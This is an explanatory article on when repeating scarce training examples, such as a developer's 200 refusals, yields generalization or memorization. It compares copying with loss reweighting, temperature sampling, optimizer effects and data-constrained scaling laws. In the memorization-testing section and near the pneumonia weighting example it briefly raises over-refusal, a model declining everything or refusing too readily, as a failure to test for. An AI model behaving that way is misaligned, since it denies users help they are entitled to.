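# Repeating scarce training examples: when it teaches general behavior and when it produces memorization

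## Why scarce examples are repeated, and how learning is told apart from memorizing

Repetition means showing a language model the same example more than once during training. Developers do it on purpose when they have too few examples of something they want the model to learn. For example, a language with few speakers may have little digital text, worked solutions to very hard problems take experts a long time to write, and a company may have only a few conversations in which an assistant rightly refuses a dangerous request. Repeating such examples gives them more influence over the finished model without anyone having to write new ones. The risk is that the model learns to reproduce the examples without getting better at handling anything else.

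Suppose a developer has 100,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 200 (0.2%) are refusals and the rest are ordinary help with letters, code and homework. The developer worries that the refusals will have too little effect among so many other examples, and wants them to make up 5% of the examples the model trains on. If the other 99,800 examples appear once each, refusals must appear about 5,250 times in total. The model therefore trains on each refusal about 26 times (5,250 / 200). This is the repeat count, R, and the number of unique refusals stays at 200 however high it is.

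The obvious alternative is to write 5,000 new refusals, and the usual reason not to is cost. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, point out that good demonstrations of long reasoning require either expensive human annotators or a careful process of generating, filtering and checking a stronger model's output. For a small language, there may be no more text to buy. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, explain that a model barely learns the scarce data if the mixture contains too little of it, but that too much means repeating the same examples until they stop helping and then do harm. The largest developers face a similar shortage of text in general. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), they already have enough computing power to train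 on more unique, high-quality text than the internet contains.

### What one showing of an example does

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, summed over the text. A correct token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6.

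Training lowers this number in small steps. The training program takes a batch of examples, works out how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly, and shifts all of them in the direction that reduces it. Each step is called a gradient update, and the learning rate sets its size. With batches of 100, one full pass over the developer's 100,000 examples (an epoch) takes 1,000 updates, and fewer than one batch in five contains a refusal. If refusals made up 5% of the examples, the average batch would contain five. Later showings of an example also have less effect than the first, because once the model predicts every token of a refusal with near certainty, the loss on it is close to zero and the example hardly changes the parameters.

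Developers train models in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. Midtraining follows, with 100 billion selected tokens. Next is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on prompts paired with model responses, where the loss normally counts only the response tokens. The last stages are preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When a prompt repeats in reinforcement learning, the model writes a new answer each time, so there is no repeated text to copy. The repetition at issue here therefore occurs mainly in pretraining and SFT.

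Developers commonly repeat examples in both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues copied their best web text up to seven times and discarded the worst. For SFT, Kopiczko and colleagues collected published recipes: two epochs over more than two million examples for Olmo 3, two or three epochs for DeepSeek-R1, and 15 for LIMO, a model trained on a small curated set of reasoning problems. Epochs multiply any copies already in the data, so two epochs over a mixture with 26 copies of each refusal bring R, the total number of times each refusal is used in training, to more than 50.

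### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

The weakest test is accuracy on the training examples. Kopiczko and colleagues measured it as the fraction of response tokens for which the model's top prediction matched the training text. For their 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, it rose from 76% after one epoch to 100% after 32. For the developer, a perfect score would mean that the 200 dangerous prompts now get their 200 refusals, but a model that had only memorized those pairs would score the same.

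The next measure is held-out loss on the same kind of data. The developer sets aside 20 of the 200 refusals before training and measures the loss on those, which means the remaining 180 need 29 showings each to fill the same 5%. If the loss on the training refusals keeps falling while the loss on the other 20 rises, the model is overfitting, or learning particulars that do not carry over to new examples. But held-out loss measures how well the model predicts the exact wording of the held-out examples, and a model can behave well using different wording. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. Held-out loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose until the eighth, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. Over the same period, an automated judge found that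 the models did the tasks as well as before or better. The judge was not an independent check, because the company had refined its training examples until they passed that same judge. Even so, a rising held-out loss is weak evidence that behavior has got worse.

The third test changes the inputs, for example by rephrasing a training request in slang, putting it inside a story, or reordering its details. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They fine-tuned two models on up to 1,000 puzzles per difficulty level, then altered the training puzzles. Some changes affected only names or the order of statements, while others replaced one logical statement so that the answer changed. The models did better when only the names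 or order changed than when the logic did. Among the training puzzles with eight characters, roughly half were ones that a model solved in their original form but failed after a small change.

The strongest test is behavior in new kinds of situation. If all 200 refusals are replies to a person asking for something dangerous in a chat, the test might have a model work alone through a folder of files, with the dangerous instruction in the ninth document. Researchers have to report how far the new situation is from the old ones, because success with one kind of novelty does not guarantee success with another. Models that Xie and colleagues trained on puzzles of one size generally improved on other sizes, including harder ones, but accuracy fell to nearly zero when the researchers swapped the roles so that knights lied.

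All the tests after the first need a control for overreach, where the model gives a learned response to prompts that don't call for it. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) counted a fact as properly learned only if the model produced it when asked in any suitable wording and did not produce it in reply to unrelated questions. Tests of refusal need a similar check for false refusals, because a model that declines everything would pass any test made up only of dangerous requests.

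The other precaution is to choose carefully what to hold out. For *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) wrote documents about invented events and held out single documents, whole styles of writing, or whole events. After training, models improved on multiple-choice questions about the events in their training documents, and improved only slightly less on questions about held-out events. Much of the gain evidently came from learning the general character of the invented material. A developer who sees improvement on 20 held-out refusals written by the same annotators as the training examples should suspect a similar effect.

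### Reciting an example and applying it elsewhere

Verbatim memorization is measured separately from the four tests on this ladder. Kirchenbauer and colleagues test for it by giving the model the beginning of a training document and checking whether it reproduces the last 50 tokens exactly. A model that does this may pass all four tests or fail most of them. Later measurements of how much training text outsiders can recover are based on the same idea.

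Memorization needs a careful definition for refusals, because many of them are stock sentences. A model that had never seen the developer's 200 refusals might well produce "I can't help with that" word for word. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Memorization in deep learning* and found no generally accepted definition of memorization. They favor one that deals with this problem. It is the probability that a model gets an example right after training on it, minus the probability that it gets the example right when training left that example out. A stock refusal scores near zero, since the model can learn it just as well from the other 199. A refusal of an odd request that resembles nothing else in the set could score high.

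*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) shows, in a mathematical model, that one network with enough spare capacity can both learn a rule and memorize exceptions to it. Researchers long treated memorizing and generalizing as opposites. The paper traces this view to classical learning theory, which guaranteed good performance on new data only for models too small to store arbitrary answers. English verbs require both abilities, since a speaker applies a rule to get "jumped" from "jump" but has to remember "went". In the mathematical model, most training labels follow a hidden rule and the rest are random, and the learner is scored on both. For many of the simple learners analyzed, the setting that best captured the rule made recall of the exceptions worse. Deeper networks, tested on images, had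 much less of this conflict.

Language models show the same mixture of memorization and generalization. In the puzzle experiments, models memorized more of the training puzzles over the epochs while also getting more accurate on unseen ones. Wu and colleagues separated the two in time. They first had a model learn invented facts by rote for 20 epochs, with a meaningless symbol where the relation should be ("Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross"). When asked in ordinary English, for example who Gene Finley's mother was, the model was right 36% of the time on average. One more epoch on 50 of the facts, with a single English wording, raised this to 76%, so a small amount of differently worded training made much more of the memorized knowledge usable.

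*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) cites Vitaly Feldman's argument that some memorization may even be necessary when a dataset has many rare kinds of case. If only one of the 200 refusals concerns forged prescriptions, no pattern across examples covers such requests, so remembering that one is the best guide to the next. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also describes word-for-word recall in finished models as vanishingly rare relative to their overall behavior.

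### Repeats, share and amount of training

The developer's plan changes three quantities, and a result that credits one of them may be due to another. Sedova and colleagues give the relation between them, here in examples where they count tokens:

R = share of the mixture × total examples processed ÷ unique examples

The table applies it to the 200 refusals, with batches of 100.

| What the developer does | Unique refusals | R | Refusal share | Gradient updates |
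|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains once on the original set | 200 | 1 | 0.2% | 1,000 |
| Copies each refusal, keeps everything else | 200 | 26 | 5% | 1,050 |
| Copies each refusal, drops 4,800 other examples | 200 | 25 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Writes 4,800 new refusals, drops 4,800 other examples | 5,000 | 1 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Trains on the original set for 26 epochs | 200 | 26 | 0.2% | 26,000 |

Copying the refusals and training for 26 epochs produce the same R, but training for 26 epochs involves about 25 times as much training and leaves refusals as rare in the data as before. To isolate the effect of repetition, the developer has to compare 25 copies of 200 refusals with 5,000 different refusals, so that refusals make up the same share of the data and both runs have the same number of updates. Kopiczko and colleagues fix the update budget, which is the total number of updates in a run, because otherwise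 a run with more repeats would also have more updates.

The same share of a training mixture can produce very different values of R. In a run of 10 billion tokens, a 5% share means ten passes over a pool of 50 million tokens but only half a pass over a pool of one billion. Sedova and colleagues found that overfitting in their mixtures began at a given number of repeats regardless of the share, so the same share was safe with a large pool and harmful with a small one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept invented material at 5% of every batch, so their smallest set, 66 structured outlines of events, was repeated much more often than the sets of full documents. The models learned least from the outlines. The experiment did not control for set size, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge, so the reason may be that outlines are a poor form for learning facts or that the models saw them too many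 times.

O'Neill and colleagues repeated one eight-epoch run with the learning rate held constant, instead of lowering it toward the end as in their other runs. Held-out loss was about the same, but the score on a general instruction-following test was 0.15 instead of 0.39. This was a single run, but some of the damage usually attributed to repeated data may come from training for many steps at a high learning rate rather than from the repetition itself.

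The share of refusals in a dataset also depends on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. If refusals average 40 tokens and other responses 400, refusals that make up 5% of the examples make up only about 0.5% of the response tokens. When the loss averages over tokens, those refusals affect training far less than the developer intended.

Even when two training runs have equal budgets, which one does better can depend on the test. O'Neill and colleagues compared repeated passes over 5,000 examples with the same number of showings drawn from 10,000, and the larger set gave lower held-out loss in all 12 comparisons. Kopiczko and colleagues gave a model either one pass over 51,200 reasoning examples or 32 passes over 1,600. On difficult mathematics and science questions, the model trained on the repeated set scored 39%, compared with 17% for the single pass, while held-out loss rose with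 the number of passes.

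## Copying an example compared with weighting its loss

The developer with 200 refusals could increase their influence by either copying each one 26 times (resampling) or showing it once and multiplying its loss by 26 (reweighting). Researchers often treat the two methods as interchangeable, and on average they are.

### The same gradient on average

The total loss on a dataset is the sum of the losses on its examples. A refusal with loss L adds k × L to that sum whether it appears k times or appears once with its loss multiplied by k. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the refusal contributes k times its own gradient either way. An update that used the whole dataset at once would therefore be the same under both methods, apart from a constant factor if the program averages the losses, since copying increases the number of examples.

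Real updates use small random batches. Let q be the natural share of refusals (0.002) and p the share the developer wants (0.05), and write g_r and g_o for the average gradients on refusals and on ordinary examples. Resampling draws a refusal with probability p, so the expected gradient of one draw is

p × g_r + (1 − p) × g_o

Reweighting draws a refusal with probability q. It multiplies the loss on refusals by p/q, which is 25, and the loss on ordinary examples by (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is about 0.95. (The ratio of these two weights is the 26 from before.) The expected gradient is

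q × (p/q) × g_r + (1 − q) × ((1 − p)/(1 − q)) × g_o = p × g_r + (1 − p) × g_o

The expectations are equal, but the individual draws behind them are very different.

### Why small batches separate them

Suppose that every example has a gradient of size 1. The second moment is the average squared size of the gradient in one draw. Under resampling every draw has a weight of 1, so the second moment is 1. Under reweighting it is

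q × (p/q)² + (1 − q) × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))² = p²/q + (1 − p)²/(1 − q) ≈ 1.25 + 0.90 = 2.15

Under reweighting, refusals make up 0.2% of the draws but contribute more than half of the second moment. The variance is the second moment minus the squared size of the mean gradient. Since the mean is the same under both methods, the additional 1.15 in the second moment under reweighting is all noise. If the refusal gradients all point in one direction and the ordinary gradients all point at right angles to it, the variance is about 0.10 under resampling and 1.25 under reweighting.

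With 32 examples per batch, about 94% of batches contain no refusal under reweighting, compared with about 19% under resampling. When a reweighted batch does contain a refusal, that example carries nearly half of the batch's total weight. The model therefore trains on many batches without refusals, then takes one large step toward a single refusal. Larger batches narrow the gap. With 2,000 examples per batch, only about 2% of batches would lack a refusal even at the natural rate.

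One large update is a poor substitute for many small ones because the gradient changes after each small update. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ and a loss of ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. If θ starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each normal update multiplies θ by 0.9, so 25 updates bring it to about 0.07. A single update with the loss multiplied by 25 moves θ from 1 to −1.5, which is further from the minimum than it started.

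*Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) analyzes when such overshooting makes training fail. Its main example has one parameter and a loss with two valleys, one for each of two groups. The second group should count for 60% of the loss, which makes its valley the deeper one, but it supplies only 10% of the data. With a learning rate of 0.5, a resampled run that started near the deeper valley stayed there, while a reweighted run that started near it jumped out and ended up in the shallower one.

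An and colleagues' stability conditions reduce to a limit on the learning rate. When updates use one example at a time, resampling is stable in a group's valley up to a learning rate of 2, whatever the group's share of the data. For reweighting, the limit is 2 × (share of the data) ÷ (desired share). That gives 0.33 for the group in the example. For a group with the refusals' shares it gives 0.08, which is 25 times lower than the limit for resampling. Lowering the learning rate does not fully solve the problem. In a second example with very small steps, they showed that a reweighted run can still spend more of its time in the shallower valley if the data are skewed enough, because the noise is greater in the rare group's valley.

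On real data, resampling did better than reweighting. One task was to predict which bank customers would open a deposit account, where refusals outnumbered acceptances by about eight to one. The score was the probability that the model ranks a random acceptance above a random refusal. Over ten runs, the score averaged 0.952 with resampling, 0.931 with reweighting and 0.928 with neither. Resampling also gave lower and steadier errors in predicting house prices. These were three-layer networks trained on small tables of data, and the bank experiment used the optimizer's default settings throughout. Since the theory predicts that reweighting needs a lower learning rate, tuning the rate separately for each method might have narrowed the gap.

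### Temperature sampling and Cooldown

Developers of multilingual models face the developer's problem on a much larger scale. A common solution is temperature sampling, which sets each language's share of the training data by the formula

share of language i = nᵢ^(1/τ) ÷ (the sum of n^(1/τ) over all languages)

where nᵢ is the amount of text in language i and τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 every language keeps its natural share, and as τ rises the shares become more equal. For the refusals, a temperature of about 2.1 would turn 0.2% into 5%, and a temperature of 5 would turn it into 22%. Recent projects vary widely in how far they go. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) used a temperature of 1.21 to lower English from 94.3% to 89.7% of a mixture with Southeast Asian languages. For the fine-tuning of a small European model, *MiniLingua* (2025) repeated samples from the smaller languages until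 all languages had equal shares. Even when an algorithm expresses its results as weights, as in *XDoGE* (2025), developers may apply them by sampling the same text several times.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, asked whether this is really the same as weighting the losses, and proved three theorems:

1. For every temperature there is a set of loss weights that gives the same loss over the full dataset. Each language's weight is its new share divided by its natural share, like the 25 for refusals.
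2. When training draws random examples, the gradients under those weights have at least as much variance as under temperature sampling.
3. The difference in variance grows as the temperature rises above 1.

With the numbers for refusals, the second moment under reweighting rises from 2.15 at a temperature of 2.1 to about 26 at a temperature of 5, while under resampling it stays at 1. Like the calculation for refusals, the proofs of the second and third theorems assume that gradients are equally large in every language. This assumption matters once the rare examples are nearly learned. If the gradients on refusals shrink to less than about a fifth of the size of the others, reweighting becomes slightly less noisy than resampling. Resampling therefore has an advantage mostly in the early part of training.

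Li, Xu and colleagues then trained translation models from English into one language with plenty of data (French or Czech, with at least 40 million sentence pairs) and one with little (Romanian, with 600,000). In the Czech and Romanian run, the variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 with weighted losses and 0.62 with temperature sampling. Temperature sampling reached a low held-out loss on Romanian sooner at every temperature tested, and the difference grew with the temperature. The weighted runs reached the same loss after enough updates.

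Faster learning came with earlier overfitting. When trained on Romanian and French at sampling temperatures of 3 and 5, the model began to overfit Romanian while it was still improving at French. This is unsurprising, since at a temperature of 5 each Romanian sentence appears about 20 times as often as it would at its natural rate. Reweighting doesn't change how often a sentence appears, so the model has fewer chances to memorize it over the same number of updates.

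This led to a schedule called Cooldown, which uses a temperature of 5 for the first half of training and 1 for the second. It repeats the small languages often early on, when repetition is most useful, then returns them to their natural rate before the model overfits. Li, Xu and colleagues tested it on translation from English into languages with between 76,000 and a million sentence pairs. They report that, compared with using natural shares throughout, Cooldown raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 3.1 points for the smallest languages and 0.7 for the middle ones, and lowered it by 0.2 for the largest. Their scores for individual languages imply somewhat smaller gains, though some are still large, such as Hausa's rise from 41.9 to 47.4. Compared with a temperature of 5 throughout, Cooldown did about as well on the small languages and 1.5 points better on the large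 ones.

They repeated the test with a language model trained on four languages. The table gives the held-out loss for each, where lower is better.

| Sampling | English (2,733 billion tokens available) | Italian (162 billion) | Chinese (39 billion) | Swahili (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares (τ = 1) | 2.67 | 3.10 | 4.23 | 4.09 |
| τ = 5 throughout | 2.91 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Cooldown | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 2.94 |

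Cooldown was better than a constant temperature of 5 on all four languages. On translation, starting with a high temperature and ending with a low one worked better than the reverse. A single switch also did better than the more gradual schedules tested. The tests measured held-out loss and translation scores, so they don't show whether the same schedule would suit a behavior such as refusal, which later training on ordinary examples might weaken.

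### What Adam and gradient clipping change

The analysis so far assumes plain gradient descent, where a gradient twice as large causes a step twice as large. Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients (M) and another of recent squared gradients (V), and takes a step proportional to M/√V. If every gradient in the run is k times larger, M and √V both grow by a factor of k, so the step stays the same size. *CreditFilter* (2026) proves this and describes the result's limits. If the gradients are scaled up only partway through the run, the effect is temporary. A fourfold increase after 100 updates nearly doubles the step size at first, but 300 updates later the steps are only 12% larger than they would have been.

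Adam cancels a factor only when it multiplies the whole loss. A factor on the refusals alone changes the mix of gradients inside each batch before Adam processes them. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows that this can greatly change how quickly a model learns each part of its data. With a loss that gave three data sources very unequal weights, a forecasting model trained with Adam learned the heaviest source within about 10 updates and the lightest within about 105. With equal weights, it learned all three in about 10 updates. Matching the overall size of the gradients did not remove the difference in learning speed between sources.

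Where refusals and ordinary examples seldom share a batch, however, Adam undoes part of the weighting. If only refusals affect a parameter, and they all push it the same way, a loss weight of 25 makes both M and √V 25 times larger. The weight therefore has no effect on this parameter, and with batches of 32 the average step stays at about 0.25 times the learning rate. Copying the refusals raises the average step to about 0.8 times the learning rate, because the parameter then receives a gradient in most batches. The difference would be smaller in a real model, where most parameters receive gradients from many kinds of example.

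Adam also reduces the need for either method. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model with Adam and with plain gradient descent. Gradient descent made little progress on rare words, while Adam improved on both rare and common words. They explain this using a simplified model in which each class of word has its own parameter. Under gradient descent, the size of a class's steps is proportional to its share of the data. Under sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the direction of each gradient, step size doesn't depend on that share. Giving rare words more weight helped plain gradient descent, as this explanation predicts.

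Rare examples are still at some disadvantage, though. In an image experiment in *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025), networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, still learned the minority group late. When the minority was 1% of the data, a larger share than the refusals here, it needed 220% to 465% more training to catch up, depending on the network.

Gradient clipping can weaken the effect of reweighting. Many training programs cap the size of each batch's gradient and scale it down if it exceeds the cap. Suppose the cap is 1 and, before weighting, all 32 examples in a batch have gradients of size 1 in the same direction. With reweighting, a batch without a refusal has a gradient of size 0.95, so clipping leaves it unchanged. A batch with one refusal has a gradient of size 1.7, so clipping scales it down by 41% and reduces the refusal's effective weight from 25 to about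 15. With resampling, the gradient in this example never exceeds 1, so clipping has no effect. A developer who reweights with clipping switched on may get much less emphasis on refusals than the weights suggest.

### When the network fits all its training data

Older research found that loss weights can lose their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, weighting the two classes by ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labeled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs the weights had no clear relation to that number.

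The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier that can separate its training data perfectly. Once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, the classifier can still lower its loss by scaling up all its parameters, which makes each correct answer more confident. Training does this indefinitely. For an example at distance m from the boundary, with parameters of scale s, the loss is roughly e^(−s × m). Multiplying that loss by k gives

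k × e^(−s × m) = e^(−(s × m − ln k))

so a weight of 25 is equivalent to subtracting about 3.2 from s × m. That is a large change when s × m is 5 and a trivial one when it is 100. As the parameters grow, the boundary settles where it is as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side (the maximum-margin solution), and the weights have no influence on where that is. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later developed a formal account of the effect for deep networks.

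The same argument applies to copying, because a second copy of an example lies at the same point as the first, and the maximum-margin boundary depends only on where the examples are. Byrd and Lipton did find that removing examples of one class had a lasting effect, since removal changes which points the boundary must separate.

In the experiments, L2 regularization restored some of the weights' effect. It adds a penalty for large parameters, which stops s from growing, so the 3.2 never becomes negligible. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and doesn't penalize large parameters, did not restore the effect. But with L2 regularization, the strength of the weighting depends on the regularization setting, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

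The effect of loss weights can take many epochs to disappear. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, its behavior took more than 100 epochs to settle under the most extreme weights. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four. A language model in pretraining is also far from fitting its data perfectly, since the same words can have many continuations. Fine-tuning on repeated examples comes closer, and the reasoning models that Kopiczko and colleagues trained for 32 epochs ended up predicting every training token correctly. Loss weights are therefore likely to have the most effect in short runs and the least in long runs over a small set of examples.

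Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, connected the problem to memorization. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Nearly all the blond people were women, so a network could do well on most of the data by relying on gender. To prevent this, they weighted the loss so that each group, meaning each combination of hair color and gender, had equal total weight. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. Larger networks made no errors on the training images and did better on average, but their error in the worst group rose above 60%.

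The larger networks had apparently used gender as a shortcut and memorized the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues explain why using a simplified model in which training favors the solution with the smallest parameters, and each memorized example makes the parameters larger. With the shortcut, the model has to memorize only the minority. The real feature is noisier, so using it requires memorizing some examples from every group, which adds more to the parameters' size when the majority is large. Removing majority examples reduces this memorization, while changing the loss weights does not. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Stronger L2 regularization also helped.

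By analogy, a model might learn from the 99,800 ordinary examples to help with everything, and store the 200 refusals as exceptions. Reducing the ordinary examples to 200 would make that less likely, but no developer could train a useful assistant on 400 conversations. Discarding data also loses statistical information. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studied retraining only a network's last layer, and found that weighting the loss worked better than discarding majority examples, by a margin that grew with the number of parameters relative to the data.

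Severe imbalance can also make a network confuse its rare classes with each other. In a classifier, the last layer holds one vector per class, and the network picks the class whose vector best matches the input. With balanced data and long training, these vectors spread out at equal angles. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) predicts mathematically that above a certain ratio of majority to minority examples, the vectors of all the minority classes become identical. It reports this "minority collapse" in image networks with seven large classes and three small ones, at close to the predicted ratio. A language model picks words instead of classes, so the result does not carry over directly, but a developer could check whether the model still distinguishes a request that calls for a flat refusal from one that calls for a referral to a doctor.

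Heavy weights may even be the wrong way to train a model when some errors are worse than others. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, assuming that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Networks trained with 99:1 weights did worse, even by that standard, than networks trained without weights whose predictions were adjusted afterward. The researchers' explanation is that the weights push the network to predict pneumonia for nearly every X-ray, so learning to tell the X-rays apart does little to reduce the loss. A comparable failure would be a model that refuses too readily because it has not learned which requests are dangerous. Copying could have the same effect, since it changes the average loss in the same way.

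### Recent tests on language models

The best recent evidence for reweighting comes from *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), in which Li, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, seven-eighths general knowledge and one-eighth mathematics. Doubling the loss weight on mathematics, with the same data, raised the score on a test of school mathematics problems from 27.7% to 38.6%. The score on a test of general knowledge also rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Larger weights improved the mathematics score further but eventually lowered the general knowledge score. For most of the range they tested, reweighting gave better combinations of the two scores than changing the proportions of the data.

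This result can be reconciled with the earlier ones favoring resampling because the data's share and weight are very different. Mathematics made up 12.5% of the data and had a weight of two. The formula that gives a second moment of 2.15 for the refusals gives 1.09 here, so reweighting adds hardly any noise. It also leaves the amount of general text unchanged, whereas a higher share of mathematics displaces some of it. Reweighting looks like a good choice for uncommon data that need a modest boost. Refusals at 0.2% with a weight of 25 are a much harder case, and the argument for copying still applies to them.

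Li, Zhang and colleagues also propose setting the weights automatically, in inverse proportion to the square root of each domain's current training loss. In runs of 240 billion tokens that also included code, this improved scores on all five benchmarks, by 7.8 percentage points on average. The rule could backfire on a small repeated set, because it would raise the weight of the 200 refusals as the model memorizes them and their training loss falls toward zero. Other methods do the opposite. *DataFlex* (2026), which reviews reweighting for language models, describes one that gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss.

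For fine-tuning, recent evidence favors copying, though the studies compare it with not copying rather than with weighting the loss. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports that showing selected examples more often improved several models on mathematics tests, including tests in formats that differed from the training data. The harm to other abilities is clearer in multilingual pretraining. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compared sampling temperatures of 1.43 and 3.33 for a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The higher temperature, which samples small languages more often, improved predictions in the smallest language but worsened them in all four of the largest. The developers chose not to boost the small languages.

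### What neither method can add

In both methods, the refusals' part of the expected gradient is a weighted sum of the same 200 gradients. Copying and weighting change the size of that sum relative to the rest of the data and how much the refusals' contribution varies between training steps, but they add no new examples. If all 200 refusals answer a person in a chat, neither method provides evidence about whether the same rule covers an instruction the model finds in a file while working alone. Any refusal there has to come from what the model learned elsewhere or from features the new situation shares with the old ones. Newly written refusals could cover the missing cases.

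## How much each additional pass is worth

A model rarely learns everything it can from a text in one pass. A second pass usually lowers the held-out loss further, though by less than the same amount of new text would. Researchers measure the value of repeats by the amount of new text that would have had the same effect, which they call the effective data.

### Converting repeats into fresh text

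The conversion starts from a scaling law, which is a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs and use to predict the loss of larger ones. The best known is the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because no model can predict every next word. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little text. The law assumes that every token is new, so it treats 10 million tokens shown four times as 40 million different ones.

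Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, replaced D with effective data. With D now standing for the number of unique tokens and R for the repeat count, the formula is

D_eff = D × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/r₁)))

The constant r₁ sets how slowly repeats lose value. The table applies the formula to 10 million unique tokens, with an illustrative r₁ of 15.

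| Passes (R) | Tokens shown | Equivalent fresh tokens | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| 4 | 40 million | 37 million | 8.5 million |
| 20 | 200 million | 118 million | 2.9 million |
| 60 | 600 million | 157 million | 0.2 million |

Each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before, and all the passes together can never be worth more than 160 million fresh tokens.

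The common rule that a corpus can be used for about four passes with little penalty comes from the same work. In runs with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, four passes over a whole corpus gave almost the same loss as an equal amount of unique text. The difference is small because four passes are equivalent to 37 million tokens of unique text out of a possible 40 million in the table, and the loss changes slowly with the amount of text. If β is 0.3, having 7% less text raises the third term of the law by only about 2%. Further passes helped less and less, and Sedova and colleagues summarize the result as useful gains up to about 16 passes and none beyond about 40.

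### When another pass raises the loss

Effective data never falls as R grows, so the formula cannot predict that another pass will make a model worse. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes over 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. At high repeat counts, the real loss was higher than the formula predicted. The error was greatest for large models with little unique text.

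Their alternative counts every repeated token as if it were fresh, then adds a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D × R)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/D

where P measures how readily a particular training setup overfits. Each pass reduces the third term by less than the pass before, while the penalty rises by the same amount every time. At some point the penalty outweighs the gain and the loss starts to rise. Doubling the size of the model doubles the penalty, as does halving the amount of unique text, so large models on small corpora reach that point first. In the most detailed version, the penalty grows faster than the number of passes, so every extra pass does more damage than the last. Even the simplest version fits better than the 2023 formula, including on the 2023 runs themselves.

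The choice of formula affects whether a developer with a fixed amount of computing power should train a small model for many passes or a large one for few. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million unique tokens. Following the 2023 formula, they trained a model with 950 million parameters for seven passes and got a perplexity, a measure of prediction error that grows exponentially with the loss, of 19.3. Following the formula with the penalty, they trained one with 2.2 billion parameters for three passes and got 17.7. The earlier advice favored smaller models and more passes, which they attribute to constants borrowed from another group's runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the single-pass results. Fitting the constants to the right runs raised this to 99% and removed the disagreement.

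Training settings can change P. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every update, much as the L2 penalty does. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. The higher setting also raised the loss when the model saw each text only once, so strong weight decay helps only in runs with enough repetition. With 250 million unique tokens and about three times the computing power at which the two settings performed equally well, the higher setting lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

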